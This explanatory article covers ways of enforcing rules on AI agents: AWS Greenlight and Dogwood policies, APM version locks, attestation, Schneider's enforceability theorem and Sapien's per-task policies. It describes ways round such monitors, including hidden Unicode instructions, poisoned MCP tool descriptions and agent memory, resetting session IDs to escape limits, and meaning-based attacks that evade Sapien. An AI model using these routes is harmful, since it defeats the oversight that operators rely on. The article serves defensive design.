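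The monitor runs outside the agent, so the agent can't change the policies. The agent can't see them either, according to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*.

According to DonanımHaber's *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*, a Turkish report, the policies are written in Dogwood, a new AWS language that can also express rules over time, such as a monthly spending limit. Greenlight translates them into Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and analyses them there. It then converts the policies that pass into SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and uses the SQL version to check the agent's calls, taking a few tens of milliseconds for each. Because the proof is about the Lean version but enforcement uses the SQL version, the guarantee depends on the two agreeing.

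Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told ITWeb that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and that agents under Greenlight never break the rules they are given. AWS said in its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

The claim about breaking a rule is defensible if the monitor covers every action and its whole trusted base works, two conditions that Garman left out. "No chance of misinterpretation" is much harder to defend. A formal rule has only one meaning, but a language model wrote it from somebody's documents, and DonanımHaber points out that meaning can get lost in that translation. Greenlight would then enforce the wrong rule without exception. The main protection is the team's review in step 4, which depends on people noticing that a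 rule differs from what they meant.

Garman also argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 loops without a mistake. (If the errors are independent, the chance is closer to 37%.) He is right that errors accumulate, but Greenlight removes only the errors that break a rule. Mistakes that the shop's policy permits, such as refunding 300 euros for the wrong order, accumulate as fast as before.

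Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, was more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech article based on an interview with him. He described the absence of a counterexample as mathematical proof that the agent stays within its defined limits, but said this applies only to the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and said that AI safety has no miracle solution. Similarly, Oracle's *From AI assistance to governed AI action* defines formal policy verification as checking an agent's planned actions against formal policies, and states that this does not prove the AI model or the whole system correct.

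Bice's example of a rule shows how much work it can take to specify one. He said an airline could tell its agent never to leave a passenger stranded, which he called a rule rather than an instruction. Before a solver can use it, somebody at the airline has to define "stranded", for example as four hours at the airport or a night without a hotel. A monitor that denies by default could also strand a passenger by blocking the only rebooking left. Bice declined to give a general estimate of how much time and money it takes to turn a company's principles into rules for agents. He said legal, finance and other departments all have requirements, which can contradict each other. Greenlight can help find the contradictions, but people have to resolve them.

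## What does a version lock establish?

A solver's result applies to the exact text it analysed. If the shop proves that its refund policy never permits a large unapproved refund and someone edits the file a week later, the proof is still correct, but it covers a file the shop no longer uses. A version lock guards against this by checking that the file in use is identical to the one somebody examined.

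### How a hash identifies a file

Many locks use SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The text "test" gives a value starting 9f86d081, and "foo" gives one starting 2c26b46b. Two people can check that they have the same file by each calculating its value and comparing the results.

There are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist. The lock's security depends on nobody being able to find them. An attacker who wants to swap the reviewed refund policy for another file with the same hash needs about 2^256 attempts by trial and error. An attacker who also writes the reviewed file needs only about 2^128, because any two matching files will do. At a trillion attempts per second, that would still take around 10 quintillion years.

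These figures assume that trial and error is the best method, which nobody has proved. People trust SHA-256 because cryptographers have looked for a shortcut for more than twenty years without finding one. The older function SHA-1 turned out to be weaker, and in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

### Pinning an agent's instructions with APM

Coding agents read text that works much like software, such as instruction files and "skills" (folders of instructions for a particular task). Microsoft's *APM* (Agent Package Manager) installs this text from repositories in git, the usual system for tracking versions of files. A project's apm.yml file lists the packages to install, for example version v1.2.0 of refund-agent.

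The label v1.2.0 is only a name, and the package's owner can attach it to different content later. A branch name such as "main" moves with every change. When APM installs a package, it therefore records what the name stood for at that moment in a lock file, apm.lock.yaml (apm.lock in older versions). In the format that Microsoft's *Lockfile specification* describes, the shop's entry might look like this, with the long values cut short:

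```
dependencies:
  - repo_url: github.com/example-shop/refund-agent
    resolved_ref: v1.2.0
    resolved_commit: 7f3c9a4d...
    deployed_files:
      - .github/instructions/refunds.md
    deployed_file_hashes:
      .github/instructions/refunds.md: "b41e07c2..."
```

The "commit" is git's identifier for one saved version of the whole repository. The last line holds the SHA-256 hash of the instruction file as APM wrote it to disk.

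The command "apm install --frozen" reinstalls exactly the recorded commits. According to Microsoft's *Security and Supply Chain*, if the lock already holds a hash, APM also recalculates the hash of a fresh download and stops if the two hashes differ. The command "apm audit --ci" later compares the files on disk with the lock. Microsoft's *Enforce in CI* recommends running it on a server before anyone can merge a change, since developers can bypass local checks.

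Suppose the instruction file mistakenly requires approval only for refunds above 5000 euros. APM records the file's hash, reproduces the mistake on every machine, and passes the file at every audit. The lock establishes which text the shop has, but not whether that text is correct.

### From the reviewed text to the running agent

Several things have to go right for an agent to act on the same text that a reviewer approved weeks earlier.

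The reviewer has to see everything in the file. Some Unicode characters are invisible on screen but readable by a language model, so an attacker can use them to hide an instruction in a harmless-looking file. APM blocks installation if it finds the most dangerous of these characters, unless the user overrides the block. It doesn't check whether visible text is malicious, and Microsoft states that a malicious instruction in ordinary English passes every check.

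The lock then has to contain the hash of the version that the reviewer read. APM keeps the lock in the project's repository, so anyone who can change the lock can make a different version the approved one. The next reviewer sees one 40-character string replace another and has to read the text that the new one identifies. A damaged lock also doesn't protect an ordinary install. If APM can't parse the lock file, it treats the file as absent. An ordinary install then writes a new lock with whatever versions the names in apm.yml point to that day, while a frozen install fails.

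A digital signature makes it harder to change the approved version. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. She uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. If the shop's installer accepted only versions that the reviewer had signed, an intruder who could edit the lock still couldn't get a new version accepted. This assumes that the reviewer has kept her private key secret and that the public key is really hers. APM had no package signatures when Foojay (2026), a site for Java developers, described it in June. Microsoft recommends requiring signed commits in the repositories that APM installs from.

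Other package systems record more. The Python Package Index page for *Chock*, a tool that turns a project's rules into checks on coding agents, lists a SHA-256 hash for each download, a statement naming the repository, commit and automated workflow that produced it, and an entry in a public log. A user can trace the download to its source code with these records, but they don't show whether the tool works.

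The files also have to stay unchanged after installation. APM recorded hashes for files that a project supplied itself, but until April 2026 its audit never compared them with the files on disk, so the audit would pass even if someone had edited such a file after installation. APM's creator, danielmeppiel (2026), added the comparison in *feat(audit): close audit-blindness gap for local .apm/ content*. His first attempt had a bug that made every install delete all 26 of the project's own deployed files. Once the check worked, it flagged two files in APM's own repository that people had edited by hand.

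The order of the commands can also hide tampering. Microsoft's *Drift Detection* warns that "apm install" overwrites every managed file with a clean copy. An audit run right after an install therefore passes even if someone had altered a file before the install.

Finally, the agent has to read the same file that passed the audit. GitHub Next's *Security Model* points out that an agent watching a folder may read an instruction file the moment it arrives. APM therefore scans the file for hidden characters before writing it. Someone could also change the file after the audit but before the agent reads it. The lock file shows which versions the project had recorded, so Microsoft's *Governance & Compliance* goes a bit too far in claiming that it answers "what was running" during an incident.

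Remote attestation provides evidence about the running machine. It needs a security chip in the server that holds a private key and a register R, which starts at zero. Before each program starts, the program before it sends the new program's hash to the chip, and the chip updates the register:

*new R = hash(old R followed by the program's hash)*

Software can change the register only in this way, so the final value depends on every program loaded and the order in which they were loaded. The shop can include the policy file too. An auditor sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the register's value together with that number, so the server can't replay an old answer. The auditor then recalculates R from the hashes of the approved versions and compares the result with the signed value.

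If the values match, the server loaded the approved operating system, monitor and policy, assuming that the chip is genuine, its key is secret, and each program reported the next one before starting it. R doesn't change if an attacker takes over the monitor later. A match also gives no evidence that the payment tool sends its calls through the monitor.

### Knight Capital: seven servers out of eight

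In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over 460 million dollars after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its servers, according to the US market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013).

Knight's SMARS system split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed new code in stages so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The eighth server never got the new code. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

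The old code still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On the seven updated servers, an order with this flag went to the new function. On the eighth, it started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when the parent order was filled.

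Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That made things worse, because those servers now had Power Peg too and the incoming orders still carried the flag.

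Comparing the hashes of the code on all eight servers would have exposed the missing copy before trading began. The SEC makes a similar point about a "simple double-check". But a version lock would not have prevented the engineers' mistake of returning the servers to a version that Knight had run for years, because every hash would have matched that version. The old code had caused no trouble until orders arrived with the reused flag, so a version's safety can depend on what other systems send it.

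A check on the software's behaviour could have stopped the orders without identifying which version was running. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and for having no automatic block on orders that exceeded a firm-wide limit. Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

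### Locks also preserve known faults

Suppose the refund-agent package's author corrects the 5000 in v1.2.1. The shop's lock still points to v1.2.0, so until someone updates the lock, every install brings back the mistake and the audit still passes.

The command "apm outdated" lists packages that have a newer version but doesn't change anything. Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies automatically, can update APM packages. If the shop accepts its updates without reading them, it gets both fixes and new faults quickly, and the lock records whatever the package's author published last. If it reads every change first, it keeps the old faults until it has finished reading. The shop could reasonably treat a corrected limit as urgent and let a reworded greeting wait, but someone has to look at the change to know which it is.

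### What a lock on an agent leaves out

Even a complete lock on an agent's files covers only part of what determines its actions.

Agents often get their tools from servers that use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Microsoft's sample lock file, GitHub's MCP server runs from a container image (a packaged program) named "ghcr.io/github/github-mcp-server". The entry contains no hash of the image, so if the publisher puts a new program under the same name, the lock file doesn't change. Adding the image's hash to the name would fix this.

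The shop has less control over a server that somebody else runs. When the agent connects, the server sends a description of each tool, which the language model receives along with its other instructions. The server's operator could add "approval is no longer required" to the description of a refund tool without touching any file in the shop's repository. The shop can save the descriptions it reviewed and refuse to connect if they change, but it can't check that the tool still works as described.

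An agent with a memory writes notes in one session and reads them in later ones. If a customer persuades it to note that the manager has approved all refunds in advance, the false note can affect every later conversation. Locking the memory would prevent this but would also stop the agent from learning anything. Documents that the agent retrieves while working, such as emails and web pages, pose the same problem. The shop can record the hash of everything the agent reads, which helps reconstruct an incident, but it can't approve emails before they arrive.

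The language model is usually outside the lock too. Microsoft's *Governance* lists the choice of model among the things APM's policies don't constrain. Most shops would use a hosted model, which they reach over the internet by name, and the provider can change the weights (the numbers that training produces) behind that name. Some providers offer dated names that they promise not to reassign, but a shop can't verify that promise with a hash because it never receives the weights.

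### Same weights, different answers

The same prompt can produce different answers even if the shop locks the model's weights as well, which it can do by running an open language model on its own servers. This can happen even with the "temperature" set to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of one).

*The Unseen Variable* summarizes an experiment that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. According to the summary, the lab sent the same prompt to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

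The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model adds very many numbers for each token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word.

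The lab attributes the change in the order of additions between runs mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the graphics chip splits up long sums, and therefore how it rounds them. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A common alternative explanation is that the chip does many calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's argument that this is not the main cause, since the usual calculation rarely contains a step that works this way.

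The lab rewrote the affected calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. Later the same month, LMSYS built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. The method slows the model down. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's page, puts the overhead at about 34%, though the figure will vary with hardware and software.

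A shop that controls its own servers can make a run repeatable, which helps it find out why the agent paid a particular refund. A customer of a hosted service can't do this unless the provider offers it. Repeatability applies only to identical input, so if the next customer words the same complaint differently, the locked model may give a different answer.

### Exclusive locks and stale checks

Programmers also use "lock" for a mechanism that has nothing to do with versions. An exclusive lock lets only one process change a resource at a time. (Smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain, can also have "time locks", which delay changes for a fixed period.)

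The shop needs an exclusive lock if it runs two agents. Suppose a customer who paid 400 euros for an order complains twice, and each agent handles one complaint. Both agents' monitors check the records, find no earlier refund and allow the payment, so the customer gets 800 euros. Each check was correct when it ran, but the first payment made the other agent's check stale, or no longer true, before the system acted on it.

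If each monitor takes an exclusive lock on the order before checking and keeps it until the payment is on record, the second monitor has to wait and then finds the first refund. An atomic compare-and-swap also prevents the second refund, but without a long wait. It replaces a value only if the value is still what the caller expects, and no other process can act between the comparison and the replacement. Here each monitor would try to change the refunded total in the database from 0 to 400 and would pay only if the change succeeded, which it would for only one of them.

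### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a stale check at Amazon made its DynamoDB database service unreachable in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, and the resulting failures lasted until the following afternoon.

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the software that kept these addresses current. A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans to each of the service's names, or endpoints. Amazon ran three copies so that the work could continue if one failed.

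Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a talk. Kazuya posted an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Here, A and B are two of the Enactors, and the plan numbers are illustrative, like the ones Howard made up. The sequence was roughly as follows.

1. A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in place, 109. It is.
2. A tries to update the endpoints, but other Enactors keep getting there first. A waits and retries, several times in a row.
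3. Meanwhile the Planner writes plans 111 to 145.
4. B applies plan 145 to all the endpoints.
5. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 145. Plan 110 is one of them.
6. A finally gets its turn at the main endpoint and installs plan 110 over plan 145. It does not repeat the check from step 1.
7. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, which is now the active plan. The main endpoint has no addresses left.

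Installing the next plan would have let the system recover, but every further update failed. With each update, an Enactor also saved a pointer to the previously active plan, in case an operator wanted to go back to it, and the code couldn't handle the fact that this plan no longer existed. Engineers had to repair the records by hand. In the meantime, DNS answered each request with an empty list of addresses and reported no error.

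Howard explained that Amazon already had an exclusive lock on each endpoint, and that A held the lock for the main endpoint when it installed the old plan. The lock guaranteed that two Enactors never updated the same endpoint at the same moment, but it didn't guarantee that they updated it in the right order. A's check went stale because A had to wait for the lock.

If A had repeated the check after getting the lock, it would have found plan 145 in place and stopped. No other Enactor could have changed the endpoint between this check and the update, because A would have held the lock throughout.

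A compare-and-swap would also have worked, and the Enactors already used something close to one. They sent their changes to Amazon's DNS service in batches, each of which the service carries out completely or not at all. Each batch began by deleting the Enactor's own lock record, which succeeds only if the record still matches what the Enactor wrote. This proved that the Enactor still held the lock, but the batch didn't check which plan was in place. If it had also required the endpoint to still point to plan 109, as the endpoint had in step 1, the whole batch would have failed in step 6.

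Either method would have kept plan 110 from replacing plan 145. The clean-up would still have had a weakness, because it chose plans by age without checking whether they were in use. Amazon kept old plans so that operators could go back to one, and if an operator had done so at the wrong moment, the clean-up could have deleted the active plan in the same way. The system needed the invariant "the active plan exists", and the clean-up could break it unless it checked which plan was active and deleted the old plans in one indivisible step.

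A version lock would not have helped, since the fault was in the code Amazon meant to run. The code had passed ordinary tests. Howard said a test could run a million times without producing this sequence of events. Amazon switched off the automation worldwide and had a corrected version running in every region by 28 October.

The team checked the correction by building a formal model of the system and having a program search its possible states for broken invariants. The original design was correct, but the code had come to differ from it in small details over the years. Even a formal model made at the start might therefore not have prevented the outage, as Howard conceded.

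## Which rules can be enforced by blocking actions?

Amazon's missing invariant, "the active plan exists", and the shop's refund rule both concern what a system does over time, which a check on files can't establish. A monitor can enforce the refund rule by blocking any call that would break it. The shop may have other rules that are just as short but that no monitor can enforce in this way:

- Every customer who returns a parcel eventually gets a refund.
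- The agent's replies never reveal whether the shop suspects a customer of fraud.

The reason is a theorem that Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

### Schneider's theorem

Schneider considered a monitor that receives the steps of one run as they happen and can stop the run before the next step. It has no access to the program's code, so it can't predict what the program will do later. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument goes like this:

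1. The monitor has only one trace to go on. The rule therefore has to classify each trace by itself, whatever the system does in other runs.
2. A run can end at any moment. If the trace so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it, even if the next action would have put things right. The rule must therefore be prefix-closed. This means that if it permits a trace, it also permits every prefix, which is what remains after cutting off the end.
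3. The monitor has to intervene at some particular step. Every trace that breaks the rule, including an endless one, must therefore break it after a finite number of actions.

Together these conditions give the exact definition of a safety property:

*every trace that breaks the rule has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair.*

refund(A17, 800) violates the refund rule if no approval is on record, and a later approval can't undo the violation because it doesn't change the order of events. Basin (2012) classifies access rules that depend on history as safety properties in general.

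The rule that every customer eventually gets a refund is a liveness property, meaning that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule is definitely broken. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer never gets paid. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money, and a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service, but the seller can still avoid delivering it by taking no action.

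A deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the shop promises a refund within 14 days and hasn't paid it by the end of day 14, it has broken the rule. A monitor still can't enforce the promise by blocking calls, because time passes anyway. The theorem limits blocking monitors to safety properties, but they can't enforce all of them. To keep this promise, the shop needs a program that pays the customer or alerts a person before the deadline.

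Blocking too much never breaks a safety property, so here too the shop has to check separately that good refunds still go through.

### The refund rule as a machine with two states

Schneider described monitors as automata, machines that are always in one of several states and change state in response to input. For order A17, the refund rule's monitor needs two states, "unapproved" and "approved", and starts in "unapproved".

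- In "unapproved", a successful approve(A17) moves the automaton to "approved". A refund of up to 500 euros leaves the state as it is. For a refund above 500 euros there is no move.
- In "approved", every call leaves the state as it is.

The monitor blocks a call if the automaton has no move for it. Here are two short traces:

| Trace | Call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
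| 1 | approve(A17), manager agrees | unapproved | allow | approved |
| 1 | refund(A17, 800) | approved | allow | approved |
| 2 | refund(A17, 400) | unapproved | allow | unapproved |
| 2 | refund(A17, 800) | unapproved | block | unapproved |

Schneider's monitor ends the run when it blocks a call, whereas a monitor for agents usually rejects the call and lets the agent try something else. Schneider argued that letting the run continue in this way doesn't make any more rules enforceable.

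The automaton needs four states for two orders and more than a million for 20. In practice, nobody draws these automata. The monitor stores the set of approved orders, called A in the shop's formal model, and looks up each order there.

### Holding actions back

Suppose the shop requires every refund to be followed by an entry in its accounts. This rule isn't prefix-closed, because it permits "refund, entry" but not "refund" alone. A monitor that can only block actions would therefore have to block every refund.

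Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analysed a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions it didn't attempt. In the shop, it would intercept the refund and report success to the agent without paying. It would carry out both the refund and the accounts entry once the agent proposed the entry, and neither if the agent never did.

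One definition of enforcement requires a monitor to be sound, so that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, so that a run that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged. Edit automata can provably meet both requirements for a class of rules called renewal properties. Such a rule permits an endless run exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes obey the rule. The rule must also permit a run with no actions, and a program must be able to decide whether a finite run obeys it. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

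The accounts rule belongs to this class if the agent finishes one refund before starting the next. If refunds overlap, the trace could be

*refund 1, refund 2, entry 1, refund 3, entry 2, refund 4, entry 3, ...*

Every refund eventually gets its entry, but at least one entry is always missing. A monitor that waits until the accounts are complete would therefore wait forever. It could instead pay each refund when that refund's entry arrives, but only if the shop lets the monitor change the order of the actions.

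Holding back an action also works only when no outside response to it is needed first. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't hold back an email while waiting for a reply to it. Similarly, if the accounts entry must contain a transaction number from the payment service, the monitor can't postpone the payment until the entry is written. The shop would do better to have the refund tool write the entry itself.

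### Rules that compare several runs

The shop's second rule, against revealing suspicions of fraud, is an example of non-interference. Whatever a customer writes, the possible replies must be the same whether or not the shop has flagged the customer.

Suppose one agent tells flagged customers that their refund will take five days and all others that it will take two. A second agent tells everyone five days. Only the first agent breaks the rule, but if a flagged customer writes in, both agents produce the same trace. A monitor that receives only this trace has to give both agents the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

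In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" for rules about the whole set of traces a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of traces. Showing that a system violates non-interference requires comparing at least two traces.

Blocking can even cause a violation. For example, an agent might tell every customer "two days" or "five days" at random, so that its answer doesn't reveal which customers are flagged. If a monitor then blocks "two days" for flagged customers, anyone who hears "two days" can work out that they aren't flagged. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing traces never breaks one.

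A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that does concern single traces. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The matching rule for the shop would forbid the agent from replying to a customer after reading the fraud flag. This rule prevents the leak through replies, but it also blocks every harmless reply the agent would have written after reading the flag.

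### Dogwood: rules with a memory

A rule such as "no refund above 500 euros" needs no memory, because the current call contains everything the monitor has to check. The approval rule needs a record of approved orders, and a budget needs a running total.

Cedar leaves the record of an agent's earlier actions to a separate program. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to those actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the interpreter turns each condition on the past into an ordinary Cedar field, then fills it in from an event log before Cedar makes its decision.

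In the format that AWS's *Temporal policies* describes, the shop's rule for approved refunds could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"approve"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule permits a refund if the approve tool has returned a manager's approval for the same order within the last 24 hours. The shop would keep its ordinary Cedar rule for small refunds. It would also need a rule that permits calls to the approve tool. Without one, the policy engine would deny the agent's request for approval and record it as an error, so the refund rule would never match.

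AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has patterns that would help with the gaps in the shop's original rule. One makes each approval valid for a single transfer. Another adds up the amounts of recent transfers, and the shop could use it to catch an 800-euro refund that the agent splits in two.

Dogwood records a "request" when it authorises a call and a "response" when the tool has returned successfully. To work, the approval rule has to check for a response, because a request shows only that the agent asked the manager.

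A spending limit has to count each transfer when it is requested, rather than when a response arrives. InfoQ retells AWS's example of an agent that starts three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses finds none yet and allows all three transfers, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. The fault resembles the stale check behind the DynamoDB outage. AWS's pattern for single-use approvals seems to have the same fault, because it only checks that no transfer has *completed* since the approval, so two transfers that start together would both pass.

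### Where the history ends

Dogwood's conditions cover only one session, which is a series of calls with the same session ID. A new session starts with an empty history. This makes the approval rule stricter, because the agent has to ask the manager again, but it makes a spending limit looser, because the total restarts at zero.

The program that makes the calls also chooses the session ID, so AWS warns that a per-session call limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". The shop can have its own software assign the IDs, so the agent can't start a new session to escape the limit. But if every conversation gets its own session, a customer who writes twice can still receive two refunds of 400 euros. The shop should enforce a firm limit on refunds per order in the payment database, which keeps its records between conversations.

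Adding or changing a temporal policy has a similar effect. AgentCore ends all open sessions, because their histories no longer match the rules in force, and every running total restarts from zero.

AWS also limits an AgentCore policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each with at most three temporal operators, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. The monthly spending limit that DonanımHaber gave as an example of a Dogwood rule would exceed that window. Temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and targets in a different AWS account or region.

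The memory also makes the rules harder to analyse. According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions, and AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language. A shop that adopted Dogwood at its release could express its approval rule properly, but could no longer use Cedar's solver to check whether the whole policy ever permits a large unapproved refund. Greenlight's translation into Lean may restore some of this ability.

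The trusted base grows as well, because a forged or missing event can change the verdict. Anyone who runs Dogwood themselves needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and storage that doesn't lose events. AWS says its reference interpreter is for trying out the language, not for production.

AWS plans to add liveness conditions to Dogwood. By Schneider's theorem, denying calls won't be enough to enforce them, so Dogwood will need some other response when a refund is overdue.

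### Sapien: rules as patterns of calls

A shop's refund agent does the same job every day, so people can write its rules in advance. A general assistant may need to send money for one request and have no reason to do so for the next. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, generate a new policy for each task. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It works before the agent has read any emails or web pages, so an attacker can't influence it through them. (If the user asks the agent to follow instructions from a web page, Sapien writes that part of the policy after fetching the page.)

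The policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of sequences. For the request "refund order A17 in full", it might be:

```
get_order(order="A17")@o . refund(order="A17", amount=PREDICATE(full_price))
```

The dot means "followed by", and "@o" stores the result of the first call under the name o. The predicate full_price is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the price in o. The agent has to look up the order before paying and can't pay an invented amount.

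Sapien turns the expression into an automaton and allows a call only if the resulting trace is a prefix of a sequence that matches the expression. The agent may therefore stop after get_order. As Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge, Sapien provides safety but not liveness, meaning it can block calls but can't make the agent finish the sequence. A planted instruction that persuades the agent to give up therefore breaks no rule.

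An ordinary regular expression has a fixed number of states and can't keep an unlimited running total. Sapien doesn't have this limit, because a Python function can add up its stored results. But the conditions can contain any Python code, so by Rice's theorem no solver can answer every question about such a policy in advance.

For their security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is more demanding than planting an instruction and seeing whether the agent obeys it. They compared Sapien with an allowlist, which permits certain tools, with any arguments, for the whole task.

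On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the language model, and the allowlist blocked 83% to 87%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and the attacks misuse tools that the task needs. Sapien blocked 65% of 212 attacks there, and the allowlist blocked 32%. The researchers used another agent to search for successful attacks and judged the remaining cases by hand, so not all of these results are proven.

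On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got through depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon attack, an agent summarising interview feedback changes a rejection into a recommendation to hire. The agent makes the right calls in the right order, and only the text is wrong. Sapien can use a second language model to compare the text with its source, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool this model too.

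Checking a call against the exact conditions took less than a millisecond, but writing the policies took much longer. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 seconds without any policy.

### When the monitor has to assume the worst

A monitor can apply a rule exactly only if it receives everything the rule refers to. Schneider noted that his rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way to read a file or send a message.

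Even a monitor that receives every call may be unable to trace the data flow, the path information takes through the system. Its record may show that the agent read a customer's file and then proposed an email to a supplier. Between the two calls, the file's contents went into a language model along with everything else the agent had read. The monitor can't determine from the calls whether the email reveals anything from the file, especially if the agent has paraphrased it. To be sure of preventing leaks, it has to treat every email as a leak.

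The number of false alarms depends on the base rate, which is the share of emails that leak something. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the agent sends 10,000 emails each month after reading customers' files, and 10 of them contain a leak. A monitor that blocks every email after a read would stop all 10 leaks, but it would also block 9,990 harmless emails.

The shop then replaces this rule with a program that examines the text of each email. It catches 9 of the 10 leaks and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless emails, which is about 200. The share of blocked emails that really contain a leak is

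*9 / (9 + 0.02 × 9,990) ≈ 4%.*

Harmless emails outnumber leaks by almost a thousand to one, so with an error rate of 2%, most blocks would be wrong. For half the blocks to be correct, the program could wrongly block only about one harmless email in 1,100.

Now suppose the shop tests the same program on 10,000 emails, of which 1,000 contain leaks. The program blocks 900 leaks and 180 harmless emails, so 83% of its blocks are correct. A test with many attacks can make a monitor look much more precise than it will be on an ordinary day.

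Even rare false alarms can cause tasks to fail. When Tiffany and colleagues ran AgentDojo's tasks without any attacks, Sapien blocked only 54 calls in 388 runs. But the agent followed just 17 of these with a call that Sapien allowed, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. Some policies were too literal. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

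The refund monitor avoids the problem of hidden data flow because its rule depends only on the order, the amount and the approval, and the monitor receives all three. The shop can make the fraud-flag rule similarly exact by keeping the flag from the agent that writes to customers. The monitor then has to block attempts to read one field, without having to determine what any reply reveals.

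## How is an invariant proved for every possible run?

The shop's refund rule has had a gap from the start: an agent that may pay 400 euros without a manager can pay 400 euros twice. To close it, the shop adopts a new invariant:

*unapproved refunds in a session total at most 500 euros.*

A refund counts as unapproved if no approval for its order is on record when the agent pays it. A session can contain any number of refunds in any order, so nobody can go through the possible runs one by one. Mathematical induction proves the invariant for all of them with two checks.

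### Two checks for infinitely many runs

Let *u* be the total of unapproved refunds so far in the session. The invariant is then *u* ≤ 500, and a proof by induction has to show two things:

1. **Start:** the invariant holds before the first call. It does, because *u* is 0.
2. **Step:** if the invariant holds in some state, it still holds after any action that the monitor allows in that state.

The start check proves that the invariant holds before the first call. The step check proves that every call preserves it, so it also holds after the first call, after the second, and so on for as long as the session lasts.

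Suppose the monitor allows an unapproved refund of *x* euros whenever *x* ≤ 500. The step check fails because the invariant holds when *u* = 400, but the monitor allows another refund of 400 euros, which raises *u* to 800 and breaks the invariant.

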